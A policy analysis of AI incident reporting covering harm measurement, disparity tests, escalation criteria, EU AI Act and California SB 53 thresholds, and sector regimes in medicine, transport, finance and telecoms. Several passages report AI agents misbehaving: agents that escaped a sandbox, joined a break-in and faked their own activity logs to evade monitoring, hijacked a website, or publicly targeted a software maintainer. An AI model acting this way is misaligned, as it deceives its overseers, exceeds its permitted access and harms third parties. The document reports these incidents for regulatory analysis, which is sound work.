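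The verdict rests almost entirely on OpenAI's test results. The researchers calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired answers, so dividing harm by exposure gives that share back, and an error in the number of users would hardly change it. The tests used especially challenging conversations, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones. The researchers also assumed that other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace as OpenAI's. That is a large assumption for platforms such as Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters and tend to agree with their users. Many of those users are teenagers, as are most of the people in the best-known suicide cases.

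Yearly totals also don't show how harm changed within 2025. On the researchers' assumptions, about 31,000 conversations a week went wrong in January 2024 (60% of 51,000) and about 29,000 in December 2025 (8% of 365,000). Harm had therefore fallen back to roughly its starting level, although there were seven times as many relevant conversations. Most of 2025's harm came before OpenAI updated its models in August. A monthly comparison would have shown both the rise and the fall, and the researchers acknowledge that their method misses such reversals.

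### Finding the group that suffers most

A system's overall incident rate can fall while one group of people does badly. A single complaint cannot reveal this, so *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues for pooling reports. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical test that compares a group's share of the pooled reports with its share of the system's users.

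Suppose that applicants over 50 make up 20% of those whom a hiring tool assesses but file 35% of the complaints. Their share of complaints is 1.75 times their share of applicants. Some of this could be because older applicants complain more readily. If they file at most 1.25 times as many complaints per unfair rejection as the average applicant, then:

relative risk ≥ 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4

The tool therefore treats this group unfairly at least 40% more often than average. To conclude this, the regulator needs only an upper limit on how much more readily the group reports unfair rejections than people do on average, not the number that go unreported.

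Reports arrive one at a time, and an analyst who runs an ordinary significance test after each one will eventually get a false alarm. Dai and colleagues require stronger evidence to account for the repeated checks and the number of groups tested. In their main example, they limit the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group to 10%.

The researchers tried the method on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. Doctors noticed individual cases in early 2021, but only later analyses of pooled reports confirmed that young men were most at risk. They replayed the reports in their original order and tested 29 groups defined by age and sex. The method flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. Depending on the version of the test, it needed 34 to 69 reports to show that their share of reports was more than twice their share of vaccinated people. The last of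 those reports arrived between 22 February and 28 March 2021. The method also found known disparities in data on mortgage decisions.

Applying this to AI would be harder. The researchers already knew to look for myocarditis, and American doctors and vaccine manufacturers have to report certain reactions. The government also publishes how many people of each age and sex have had a vaccine. With a hiring tool, usually only the company knows who applied, so a regulator would have to make it disclose that.

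### What stays hidden

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a case must pass to enter an incident database. Somebody has to be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the harm has to fit its definition. Losses compound across the filters, so if half of all cases passed each one, fewer than 2% would reach the database.

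The incidents that outsiders detect are mostly sudden, dramatic and reported in English, with victims who are able to draw attention to the harm. The researchers contrast these with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No applicant can afford to pursue it and no journalist writes about it. The lender eventually replaces the model, and nobody ever identifies the pattern.

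Better statistics can't make up for missing reports. If a group suffers harm twice as often as average but is half as likely to report it, its share of reports will match its share of users, and the test by Dai and colleagues will not detect the difference. The test also needs reports to record which group each person belongs to. The vaccine reports did not record ethnicity, so the test could not have detected a difference between ethnic groups.

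Deliberate misuse is hard to measure for another reason. Attackers do not disclose how often they try, and their failed attempts usually go unreported, so analysts have no good figure for exposure. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

For harm that is too private or too widespread for individual reports, they recommend population surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. A regulator could also test the credit-scoring model by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. That would expose the pattern even if nobody complained.

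## Whether the reporting rules catch serious incidents

A company that finds an incident must then decide whether the incident meets the reporting criteria. Gomez and colleagues examined whether such criteria identify the incidents that matter. They wrote their own criteria, based on AI laws and on rules from fields such as public health and finance, and applied them to ten incidents. They then used the difficulties they met to criticise the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, though they did not apply either law to the ten incidents.

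### Eight criteria and ten incidents

The framework decides whether an incident needs an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. **Causation:** whether AI helped to cause the incident, and how confident the assessor is of this.
2. **Scope:** whether an existing legal exemption, such as one for military uses, applies.
3. **Immediate escalation:** whether a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone copied out a model's weights, or a developer lost control of a model. Any of these is enough, even if it has harmed nobody.
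4. **Pattern:** whether the incident shares a root cause with other recent ones, in which case the assessor judges them together.
5. **Harm:** what kind of harm occurred, and whether it reached level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic).
6. **Spread:** whether containing the incident requires countries to work together.
7. **Irreversibility:** whether permanent damage in one country affects others.
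8. **Near miss:** whether a narrowly averted incident revealed a fault that other systems or countries share.

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, and "alert" means sharing information or lending expertise is enough. "Discard" means no international response is needed, although a national authority might still have a lot of work to do.

| Incident | Result |
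|---|---|
| A state-sponsored group linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexual deepfakes of real people, including children | Escalate |
| Researchers got into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
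| A coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities to a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with generative AI | Escalate |
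| A pro-Russian network of more than 280 websites seeded AI training data with disinformation | Escalate |

At the peak, Grok's users were making about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. AI had clearly helped to cause the harm, no exemption applied, and deepfakes are not on the list for immediate escalation. A single image might rate only level 2 or 3. But the images shared a root cause, so under the fourth criterion the researchers judged them as one cluster, which was severe and widespread enough to escalate.

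The researchers also considered psychological harm from chatbots, starting from OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 users a week showed signs of a crisis. For any one conversation, nobody can say whether the harm would have happened without the chatbot, and most conversations would be too minor to escalate. Grouping the conversations again changed the result.

Both results depend on harm of at least level 4, but the researchers report that neither case reached level 4 in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Each scored level 3 in several categories, and the framework has no rule for combining scores across categories. Under a strict reading of the scale, both cases would have failed the fifth criterion. The researchers' view that the harm was severe is reasonable, but they escalated these cases more on their own judgment than on the criteria.

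The ricin case ended differently because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. If chat records had shown a model giving real help with the poison, the third criterion would have escalated the case at once. The same plot could therefore get the lowest or the highest outcome, depending on records that may be held only by the developer. Gomez and colleagues use the term "detection asymmetry" to describe how developers see most of the early signs but have the least incentive to report them. Issuing an alert and asking developers to search their logs would make more sense than discarding the case.

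The same researchers wrote the test's criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results, and they acknowledge that other assessors might disagree. They picked incidents to cover different kinds of risk, so the split of five, two and three is not an estimate of how often such criteria work. Nearly all ten were notable events, so the test also can't show how many trivial events the framework would escalate by mistake. The criticisms of the two laws are more reliable because anyone can check them against the texts.

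### Rules that wait for harm

Gomez and colleagues object that both laws mostly require a report only after harm has occurred, even for events such as the theft of a model's weights. They are right, but they cite the wrong part of SB 53. They cite the definition in the California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107*, which counts a theft if it leads to death, injury or property damage. That definition helps define which employees the whistleblower chapter protects. The reporting duty uses section 22757.11(d) of the Business and Professions Code, which counts a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025). This narrower definition strengthens their argument.

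The paper also interprets the EU clause, Article 3(49), correctly, although signatories of the Code of Practice probably have to report a theft of model weights even if no one has been hurt.

The reporting rules have a larger gap when a model helps someone make a weapon. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (September 2026) refers to several apparent attempts by individuals to create bioweapons with AI products. If a model gave such a person expert help and the police stopped the plot before anyone was hurt, the developer would probably not have to report the incident in California or the EU.

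Waiting for harm before requiring a report makes the rule clear, and the best other defence of it is that the state has other sources of information. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies can check their claims. But summaries about internal use would not cover a customer who asks for help with a weapon, and the Carnegie report concludes that California must ensure it gets enough information on serious incidents.

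Gomez and colleagues would require reports before harm occurs only when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts, and no single party can see both the danger and the resulting harm. The World Health Organization follows similar logic in requiring countries to report certain diseases from the first case. The theft of a frontier model's weights could well meet all three conditions, while an ordinary wrong answer from a chatbot would not.

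### Incidents judged one at a time

SB 53's catastrophic threshold counts only casualties and damage "arising from a single incident", so, as Gomez and colleagues point out, there is no way to add up smaller harms. The clauses on theft of model weights and loss of control don't need such a rule, because one injury is enough to trigger them.

Even added together, the Grok deepfakes would not have been reportable in California. They caused no deaths, and the definition does not list making sexual images among its crimes. Users also asked for the images, and the clause on crimes covers only what a model does without meaningful human oversight.

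The researchers' reading of the EU law is less complete. They note that the AI Act mentions harm spreading "at scale across the value chain" but has no procedure for detecting patterns. They do not discuss "widespread infringement", the Act's term for harm across several member states. Under Article 3(49)(c), a single deepfake that infringed fundamental rights could also count as a serious incident in principle, so the difficulty is proving the infringement.

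Counting casualties separately for each incident makes sense. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and contributes to a serious injury for one in ten million of them each year. If those 100 injuries were added together, the developer would pass the 50-casualty threshold about every six months, even if the injuries had nothing in common. A law meant for catastrophes would then apply permanently to any product with enough users.

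The researchers avoid this by grouping incidents only if they share a root cause and occur within a set period. If a faulty update made a chatbot recommend dangerous doses of a drug and 60 people were seriously injured within a month, those injuries would naturally count as one incident. California could add such a rule without abandoning its focus on catastrophes.

### Thresholds nobody can test

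The researchers also use Article 3(49)(c) as their main example of a threshold that developers cannot apply. A developer would have to list every EU obligation that protects fundamental rights, decide what infringes each one, and work out what an infringement would look like in its own data. The threshold of "serious harm to a person's health" in Article 3(49)(a) raises a similar problem because a developer rarely has medical information about its users.

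Laws often use words such as "serious" and leave regulators and courts to define them more precisely. A company can't escape a vague duty by staying just below a numerical threshold, but this approach works only if somebody supplies the detail. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) offers clearer definitions and practical examples for high-risk systems. A&O Shearman notes that the guidance does not cover general-purpose models with systemic risk. For those models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* describes a separate template, which helps a company write a report, but the company must first decide whether one is required.

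SB 53's thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion are easy to understand but very high. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users and still falls below both. They prefer several moderate thresholds, like those in the EU's rules for financial firms. California can reply that its law is meant for catastrophes and that other laws cover ordinary breaches.

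The researchers do not criticise SB 53's vaguest threshold, which covers models that deceive their developer. Such deception is reportable even if nobody is injured, but only if it "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows how hard this is to apply. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack and that METR's investigation found agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. That looks very much like deceiving a developer to get round its monitoring. Yet Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR's findings came out later that month, so Snow may not have known about the logs.

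KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons why the law, SB 53, did not apply: nobody died or was injured, and the law excludes the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability. If the exclusion does not apply, whether SB 53 covers the incident depends on whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law doesn't explain how to judge that.

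A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is a fair reason not to require a report about a stolen password, but it is much weaker when hundreds of agents break into another company without being instructed to, because this is close to the loss of control the law is meant to warn about.

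### Continuing harm

The deadlines in Article 73 of the EU AI Act and section 22757.13(c) of California's code run from the moment a company learns of an incident. Gomez and colleagues argue that these deadlines don't suit "standing conditions", which are low-level harms that continue across a large population with no clear beginning or end. If psychological harm from chatbots counts as an incident, developers must report it constantly and the reports become meaningless, but if it doesn't count, regulators never hear about it.

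This is a fair reading of the deadlines, but a continuing harm can still include distinct events. If a chatbot contributed to a suicide, the EU's clause on deaths could apply to that case on its own. The strongest argument for rules based on events is that they give a regulator a definite case to investigate, although they cannot show whether such cases are becoming more common.

As a remedy, the researchers propose that developers report abnormal changes in the rate of harm. Regulators and developers would first agree on categories of harm. Developers would then continuously measure the rate in each category and report a sudden rise above the usual level, a sustained increase, or a rate above a fixed limit.

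Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users, of whom 0.07%, or 70,000, show signs of a crisis. Its developer must report any increase of more than 10%, to above 77,000. Chance would almost never cause this, since random variation in such a large count would usually be only a few hundred. But if the developer adopted a new classifier that wrongly flagged one more user in every 10,000, the count would rise to 80,000 even if nobody's health had changed. A different classifier could just as easily hide a real increase.

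Nobody yet knows the normal level, because OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures only from one-off studies. Public databases contain too few cases to reveal trends, and the developers hold the large datasets. Gomez and colleagues expect a reliable baseline to require sustained data collection and probably pooling data across companies.

Until then, each developer would choose its own baseline, and a chatbot that was harmful from the start would have a high baseline. If the baseline were reset every year with a tolerance of 20%, the rate could rise by 15% a year and double in five years without being reported. A fixed limit would prevent this, but someone would have to decide how much psychological harm is acceptable.

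An overall rate can also hide harm to vulnerable users. If teenagers made up 5% of the chatbot's users and their rate of crises doubled from the average, the overall rate would rise by only 5%, half the increase that triggers a report. The researchers want severity scales to consider who is harmed, and point out that developers already estimate users' ages and look for signs of mental health risk. Separate limits for teenagers would be a simple way to use that information.

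### Reports filed so far

There is no public count of reports under SB 53. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and the versions sent to the legislature and governor may have trade secrets removed. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to produce an anonymised summary every year from 1 January 2027, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal research site.

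Until the summary appears, outsiders can't tell whether companies have had no incidents to report or have failed to report them. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also did not cover break-ins by models from Anthropic and Meta, or a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. The public has relied on the companies' accounts of the Hugging Face break-in and on outside investigators who agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded.

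Slightly more is known about Europe. Hennis (2026) reports in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI filed a report the AI Act may not have required, but this is a weak source because Hennis writes for a training company. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

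OpenAI did not file a formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Two incidents at the same company, one reported and one not, are too few to show how well the rules work.

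The AI Office can request information from providers without waiting for a report. It gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such questions can make up for a missing report only if the regulator already suspects that something has happened.

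California may change its rules. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the governor's November recommendations include wider incident reporting. In December Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would lower the catastrophic threshold from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). The bill would also require developers to disclose loss-of-control incidents, a requirement that would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in. The lower threshold alone would not have made the break-in reportable, because it injured nobody.

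## Applying the standards in medicine, transport, finance and telecommunications

Many companies that will have to report AI incidents already report other kinds of incidents. Medical device makers report injuries, carmakers report crashes and banks report outages. The authorities that collect these reports have staff, forms and legal powers, but they designed most of their forms for failures quite different from those of AI.

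### Medicine

In the United States, manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain problems with medical devices to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which keeps the reports in a database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The requirement therefore includes near misses, which AI laws rarely cover. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five if the company has to act quickly to protect the public.

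*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 on 823 AI devices, an average of just over one per device. Of these, 857 described malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. Nothing in the written accounts of the two deaths indicated that the device was to blame.

The reports are also concentrated in two products. A system that identifies microbes in patients' samples accounts for 319 and a blood glucose monitor for 275, together 63% of the total. (The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the events, but this doesn't fit its own breakdown, in which the four largest product categories make up 82%.) These counts don't necessarily mean that the two products are worse than the rest, because their makers may simply report more diligently, as Babic and colleagues point out,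 and MAUDE has no figures on how often anyone uses a device. The lack of reports about hundreds of other products is harder to interpret, since those products could be safe or could be failing in ways that nobody recognises.

None of the 943 reports gives the location of the event. 32% give no date, compared with 22% for devices in general, and 73% don't record whether a health professional submitted them, compared with 43%. These gaps matter more for AI, because a model that reads scans well in the hospital where it was trained may do badly in another with different patients. An analyst can't detect this without knowing where the errors happened.

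The word "malfunction" also fits AI poorly. A glucose monitor that shows the wrong number has clearly malfunctioned. But a model that misses more tumours in one ethnic group than in another may be running exactly as its maker built it, and each missed tumour looks like an ordinary error.

Many failures of hospital AI may never be reported to MAUDE, because tools that write notes or summarise records often don't count as medical devices. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes that hospitals review such failures themselves, as doctors already do with deaths and complications. Staff would reconstruct what the tool produced and what people did with it, without assigning blame. They would also review near misses, such as a summary that left out a patient's drug allergy, even if a nurse caught the omission. This is probably the best way to learn how staff and software fail together, but other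 hospitals benefit only if the one that reviewed the case shares it.

In Europe, a general AI law adds fairly little in these sectors. Makers of AI medical devices will keep reporting injuries under device law, and the AI Act will require only reports on fundamental rights from them. In China, 宋 reports that CAICT plans to trial YD/T 7173-2026 in medicine and finance and wants the trials to yield experience that other industries can copy. The hospital trials should be a hard test of the standard, since its published grading examples concern losses to organisations.

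### Road vehicles

An order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required crash reports for two kinds of driving system since June 2021. Automated driving systems, such as those in robotaxis, do all the driving under certain conditions. Level 2 driver assistance systems steer and control speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road.

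A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The company does not first have to decide whether the system caused the crash. This is an advantage over the EU AI Act, where the duty to report depends on a likely causal link.

NHTSA published its first counts in June 2022, covering just over ten months. Companies had reported 392 crashes with Level 2 systems and 130 with automated driving systems. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392. Its cars send data automatically, so Tesla could learn of a crash within minutes, while some other carmakers had to wait for a customer to complain. Tesla also had far more of these systems on the road than most of its competitors. NHTSA warned against using the counts to compare manufacturers, since the order does not require companies to report the miles driven with each system.

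Mandatory crash reports can omit crucial facts or arrive late. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise told NHTSA about the collision but omitted the dragging, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla over crash reports that had arrived months late. Tesla attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection.

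A third amendment to the order took effect on 16 June 2025, giving companies five days instead of one to report a serious crash. For automated driving systems, companies had to report minor crashes only if property damage was likely to exceed $1,000. They no longer had to report Level 2 crashes if the only trigger was that a vehicle needed towing. These are defensible ways to cut paperwork, and the longer deadline may well produce better reports. But anyone who compares crash counts from before and after June 2025 could mistake the change in the rules for an improvement in safety.

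The order also misses failures that don't involve a crash. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo robotaxis stopped at unlit traffic lights and blocked streets. A stopped car can cause a death by delaying a fire engine. The EU AI Act would not fill this gap in Europe, because it leaves cars almost entirely to vehicle safety law.

### Finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers incidents in their computer systems, whether or not AI is involved. Gomez and colleagues cite four of its thresholds as a model for AI laws:

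- more than 10% of users, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours
- effects in two or more EU member states
- a financial impact of more than €100,000.

An incident generally counts as "major" if it affects a critical service and meets at least two of these thresholds, which also include more than two hours of downtime in a critical service. The firm must notify its supervisor within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. The firm must then send a fuller report within 72 hours of the first notification and a final one within about a month.

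Unlike SB 53, DORA also requires firms to assess small incidents together if they have the same apparent root cause and occur at least twice in six months. Suppose a bank has 400,000 clients and its AI fraud filter wrongly blocks payments by 25,000 of them for an hour, costing €60,000. Four months later, the same fault blocks payments by 22,000 other clients and costs €55,000. Neither incident meets any threshold alone, but together they affect 47,000 clients (11.75%) and cost €115,000, so the bank has to report them as one major incident.

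This would be a good model for AI rules, but it only combines incidents within one firm. If a faulty update to a widely used fraud filter caused one incident at each of ten banks, no bank would have a second incident to combine with the first. Only the filter's provider, or a supervisor who received reports of incidents below the threshold, could see that they had the same cause.

DORA is also poorly suited to detecting AI that is unfair but reliable. A credit model can reject too many applicants from one district without any downtime. This would fall under the AI Act's clause on fundamental rights once the high-risk duties apply. The Act generally puts financial supervisors in charge of banks' high-risk AI, so the same supervisor might receive reports under both laws.

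Outsiders can't easily judge how many incidents firms fail to report under DORA, because the individual reports are confidential. Even with access to the reports, it would be hard to count the incidents that involved AI, because the form sorts root causes into malicious actions, process failures, system failures, human errors and external events. A bad AI decision could fit at least two of these categories.

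### Telecommunications

India has no general AI law, but it has an official standard for recording AI incidents in telecoms. The standard, TEC 57090:2025, sets out the structure of an incident database for telecoms and other "critical digital infrastructure". The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a technical body in the communications ministry, produced it, and a notice in the Gazette of India (2026) gave it official status on 24 April 2026.

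Avinash Agarwal, who works at that centre, and Manisha Nene of India's Defence Institute of Advanced Technology did much of the groundwork. In *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), they propose an incident record with 30 fields, four of which are hidden from the public because they concern the person who submits the report. Six fields appear in neither the AI Incident Database nor the AIAAIC Repository: severity, causes, software version, and harm to property, mental health and human rights.

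The version field may be the most useful of the six. If an operator's network slows down after an update, an investigator needs to know which version was running and whether other operators had installed it.

Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy*, base their case for a separate telecoms incident-reporting scheme on failures that are neither cyberattacks nor data breaches. They describe an AI model that aims a mobile mast's radio beams at users. Its developers train it on data from people who walked diagonally across a square test area, then test it on data from the same people. The model passes, but in use it gives a worse signal to everybody away from the diagonal, and the operator's standard tests never detect the problem.

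India's telecom rules require companies to report security incidents within six hours, but they don't cover an AI failure that weakens a network's signal without an attack. If no personal data leaks, data protection law doesn't apply either. The EU's definition would not cover the failure, because a weak signal is not a "serious and irreversible" disruption. Agarwal and Nene therefore want Indian telecom law to require reports of high-risk AI failures, with an existing body such as the Telecommunication Engineering Centre in charge. Agarwal's employer would gain from this, but the gap in the rules is easy to verify.

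The notice in the Gazette made the structure of the database official but did not create a duty to report incidents, so an operator that reports nothing does not break the formatting rules. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* describes the earlier draft as favouring learning and self-regulation over penalties. That may encourage candour, but the evidence from elsewhere is discouraging. Operators worry about their reputations, and the public databases contain few telecom failures, though nobody can yet estimate how many are missing.

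### Severity scales that cannot be compared

Suppose an AI fault deprives 60,000 people of a service for three hours and injures nobody. The severity depends on the service they lost.

| Service and rules | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Payments at a bank with 500,000 clients, under DORA | Major: 12% of clients and more than two hours of downtime |
| A regional mobile network, in Agarwal and Nene's scheme | Moderate |
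| A glucose monitoring app, under FDA rules | A malfunction, reportable if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
| Robotaxis that stop in the street, under NHTSA's order | Nothing to report without a crash |
| Any company's key business, under YD/T 7173-2026 | Severe, if the business comes to a halt |

A government could not meaningfully add up "major" and "severe" incidents across medicine, transport, finance and telecommunications. Agarwal and Nene (2025) note in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* that no standardised method exists for assessing severity, and they suggest common thresholds based on harm.

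The telecoms severity scale reserves "critical" for events such as nationwide outages and rates minor interruptions "low". If an electricity supplier's AI agent wrongly disconnected one house, the incident would presumably be rated low, even if somebody on a ventilator died. The scheme records physical harm in a separate field, so an analyst who read the whole record would notice the death, but one who sorted incidents by severity might miss it.

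Reports would be more useful if each one gave the underlying quantities, such as the number of people affected, the hours lost, the injuries and the cost. Each authority could then work out its own grade, and researchers could compare incidents across sectors without relying on the grades.

### One event, several authorities

If an intruder tricks a phone company's AI firewall and copies customer records, the attack is a telecom security incident, a general cybersecurity incident and a data breach. In India, these fall under three sets of rules. Each set is justified because different people usually repair networks and protect privacy.

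The greater danger is that each authority sees only part of the problem. Suppose a diagnostic model sold in the EU misses more cancers in women over 70 than in other patients. The device authority receives a few reports of late diagnoses, none of them unusual. The authority responsible for fundamental rights receives a discrimination complaint that doesn't name any patients. Each authority might consider its own evidence too weak to pursue. Officials could connect the two cases if the first authority issued a reference number and the company repeated it on every later form. But the company would have to know that the reports concerned the same fault, so the forms also need to identify the model.

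### Records that do not mention AI

In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) reviewed a sample of medical device databases from around the world. Most did not mark which devices contained AI, so the researchers had to look up the category codes of products they already knew, then screen everything else with similar codes by hand. They also tried automated text analysis, but it was not accurate enough.

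An "AI involved" box would be easy to add to an incident report form, but the person filling it in often won't know whether it applies. A nurse may see only a wrong reading, and a bank clerk only a blocked payment. Manufacturers do know, but Ong and colleagues warn that marketing and investment considerations may influence whether companies describe a product as AI. The researchers doubted some of the entries even in the FDA's own list of AI devices.

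The better method is to record the exact product and version, then look them up in a register of which products use AI and which models they contain. The person filing the report doesn't have to judge whether the product uses AI, and officials can correct the register later without reopening thousands of reports.

### Models that belong to no sector

A register of that kind would also help with general-purpose models. If an update made a language model more likely to drop the word "not" when summarising long documents, a hospital's summary could turn "not allergic" into "allergic", a bank could misread a payment instruction, and a phone company could restart the wrong equipment. Each organisation would fix its own problem. Any reports they filed would go to three different regulators, none of which supervises the company that trained the model.

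In Europe, the AI Office could connect such cases because it supervises the developers of these models, but it would need the sector authorities to tell it the model's name and version. Other failures, such as the psychological harm some people suffer in long conversations with a chatbot, fall under no sector authority. Even the proposal for hospital reviews, which would examine a doctor's use of an unapproved consumer chatbot for patient care, excludes patients who consult one at home.

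### What reporting costs a small firm

Agarwal and Nene list limited money and staff among the barriers to reporting, especially for smaller organisations. For example, a company with 15 employees might sell a summarising tool to hospitals, banks and phone companies, and investigate 40 complaints a year. Its customers want to know whether each complaint is reportable under their own rules. If checking a complaint against one set of rules takes three hours, checking all 40 against three sets takes 360 hours a year, or nine working weeks. If the company could record the facts of each complaint once in two hours, then check them against each set of rules in half an hour, the total would fall to 140 hours.

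Lawmakers can also exempt small firms, as DORA does for the very smallest in its rule on combining incidents. An exemption makes sense for a small insurer with few clients, but less so for a small software company, because 15 people can write a tool that 500 hospitals use. Bommasani and colleagues mention the number of users as one possible basis for thresholds, which for software suppliers would be fairer than revenue or headcount.

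### One standard, separate standards or a common core

Standards bodies are already working on a single format for incident reports. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* set out 29 criteria for describing an AI incident in 2025, and the OECD then asked ISO and IEC to turn them into an international standard, ISO/IEC 25870. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence*, which contains the proposal, argues for agreeing on a format now because countries are beginning to require incident reports. If each country designs its own form, companies will face conflicting demands, nobody will be able to pool the data, and aligning the forms afterwards would take much longer.

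A single standard for all sectors would cover products that have no regulator of their own, as well as failures such as a language model dropping the word "not". But it would work badly if it also set the same thresholds and deadlines for every sector. The share of clients affected is a sensible measure of a payment failure but is useless for a faulty heart monitor, and any definition broad enough to cover both would have to be vague. Deadlines differ too, because a supervisor may need to hear about a failed payment system within hours, while a device maker may need weeks to find out why a scan was misread.

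Separate sector standards avoid this. Sector regulators know the technology, and they can already inspect companies, order recalls and impose fines. Bommasani and colleagues argue that regulators could use their existing powers to deal with some of the risks that AI incident reports reveal. For a country like India, with no clear plan for a general AI law, amending telecom rules is also much quicker than waiting for one. The main reason to doubt the sector approach is its record in medicine. The FDA has had mandatory reporting for decades, a legal definition that covers near misses, and a public database, but its reports on AI devices still don't show where any of the events happened.

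The third option is a common core with an annex for each sector. All sectors would record the same few facts in the same way, and each would add its own details, thresholds and deadlines. The draft of ISO/IEC 25870 could serve as this core. Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* describes a working draft with 36 data elements, which its drafters have compared with the FDA's forms, EU device law, the AI Act and SB 53. The draft does not specify who must report, when, or to whom, so a sector regulator could adopt it without changing its own deadlines.

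ETSI, a European standards body for telecoms and digital technology, has gone further with *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), which sets up a decentralised system in which different groups can publish their own formats and find one another's. While preparing it, the committee found that people concerned with AI safety and those concerned with AI security needed different information. Part 2 (2026) therefore supplies a general record based on the OECD's work, and a third part adds one for security. India is also extending its scheme beyond telecoms operators. The UN's telecoms agency, ITU (2026), lists an Indian proposal from June to revise a draft version of the scheme for cable networks.

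A common core is the best of the three if it is short and compulsory. Most of the fields in ETSI's general record are optional, and MAUDE shows that people leave optional fields blank. Longer forms are also less likely to be complete. If reporters fill in each field 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 2% of reports with 36 fields will be complete, compared with 43% of reports with eight. The eight fields could be the date, the place, the product and version, the underlying model, what the system did, who was harmed, how many people were affected, and the shared reference number. The sector's own investigation can establish causes and severity grades later.

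Such a core would not make reporting more honest or more frequent. Cruise's report form had room to describe the dragging, but the company left it out. Sector regulators have inspectors and can impose penalties, so they are better placed than a standards committee to deal with both problems.

The target date for ISO/IEC 25870 is 19 October 2027, about six weeks before the EU's high-risk duties begin to apply, so authorities that need a working form by then will probably have to design their own first.

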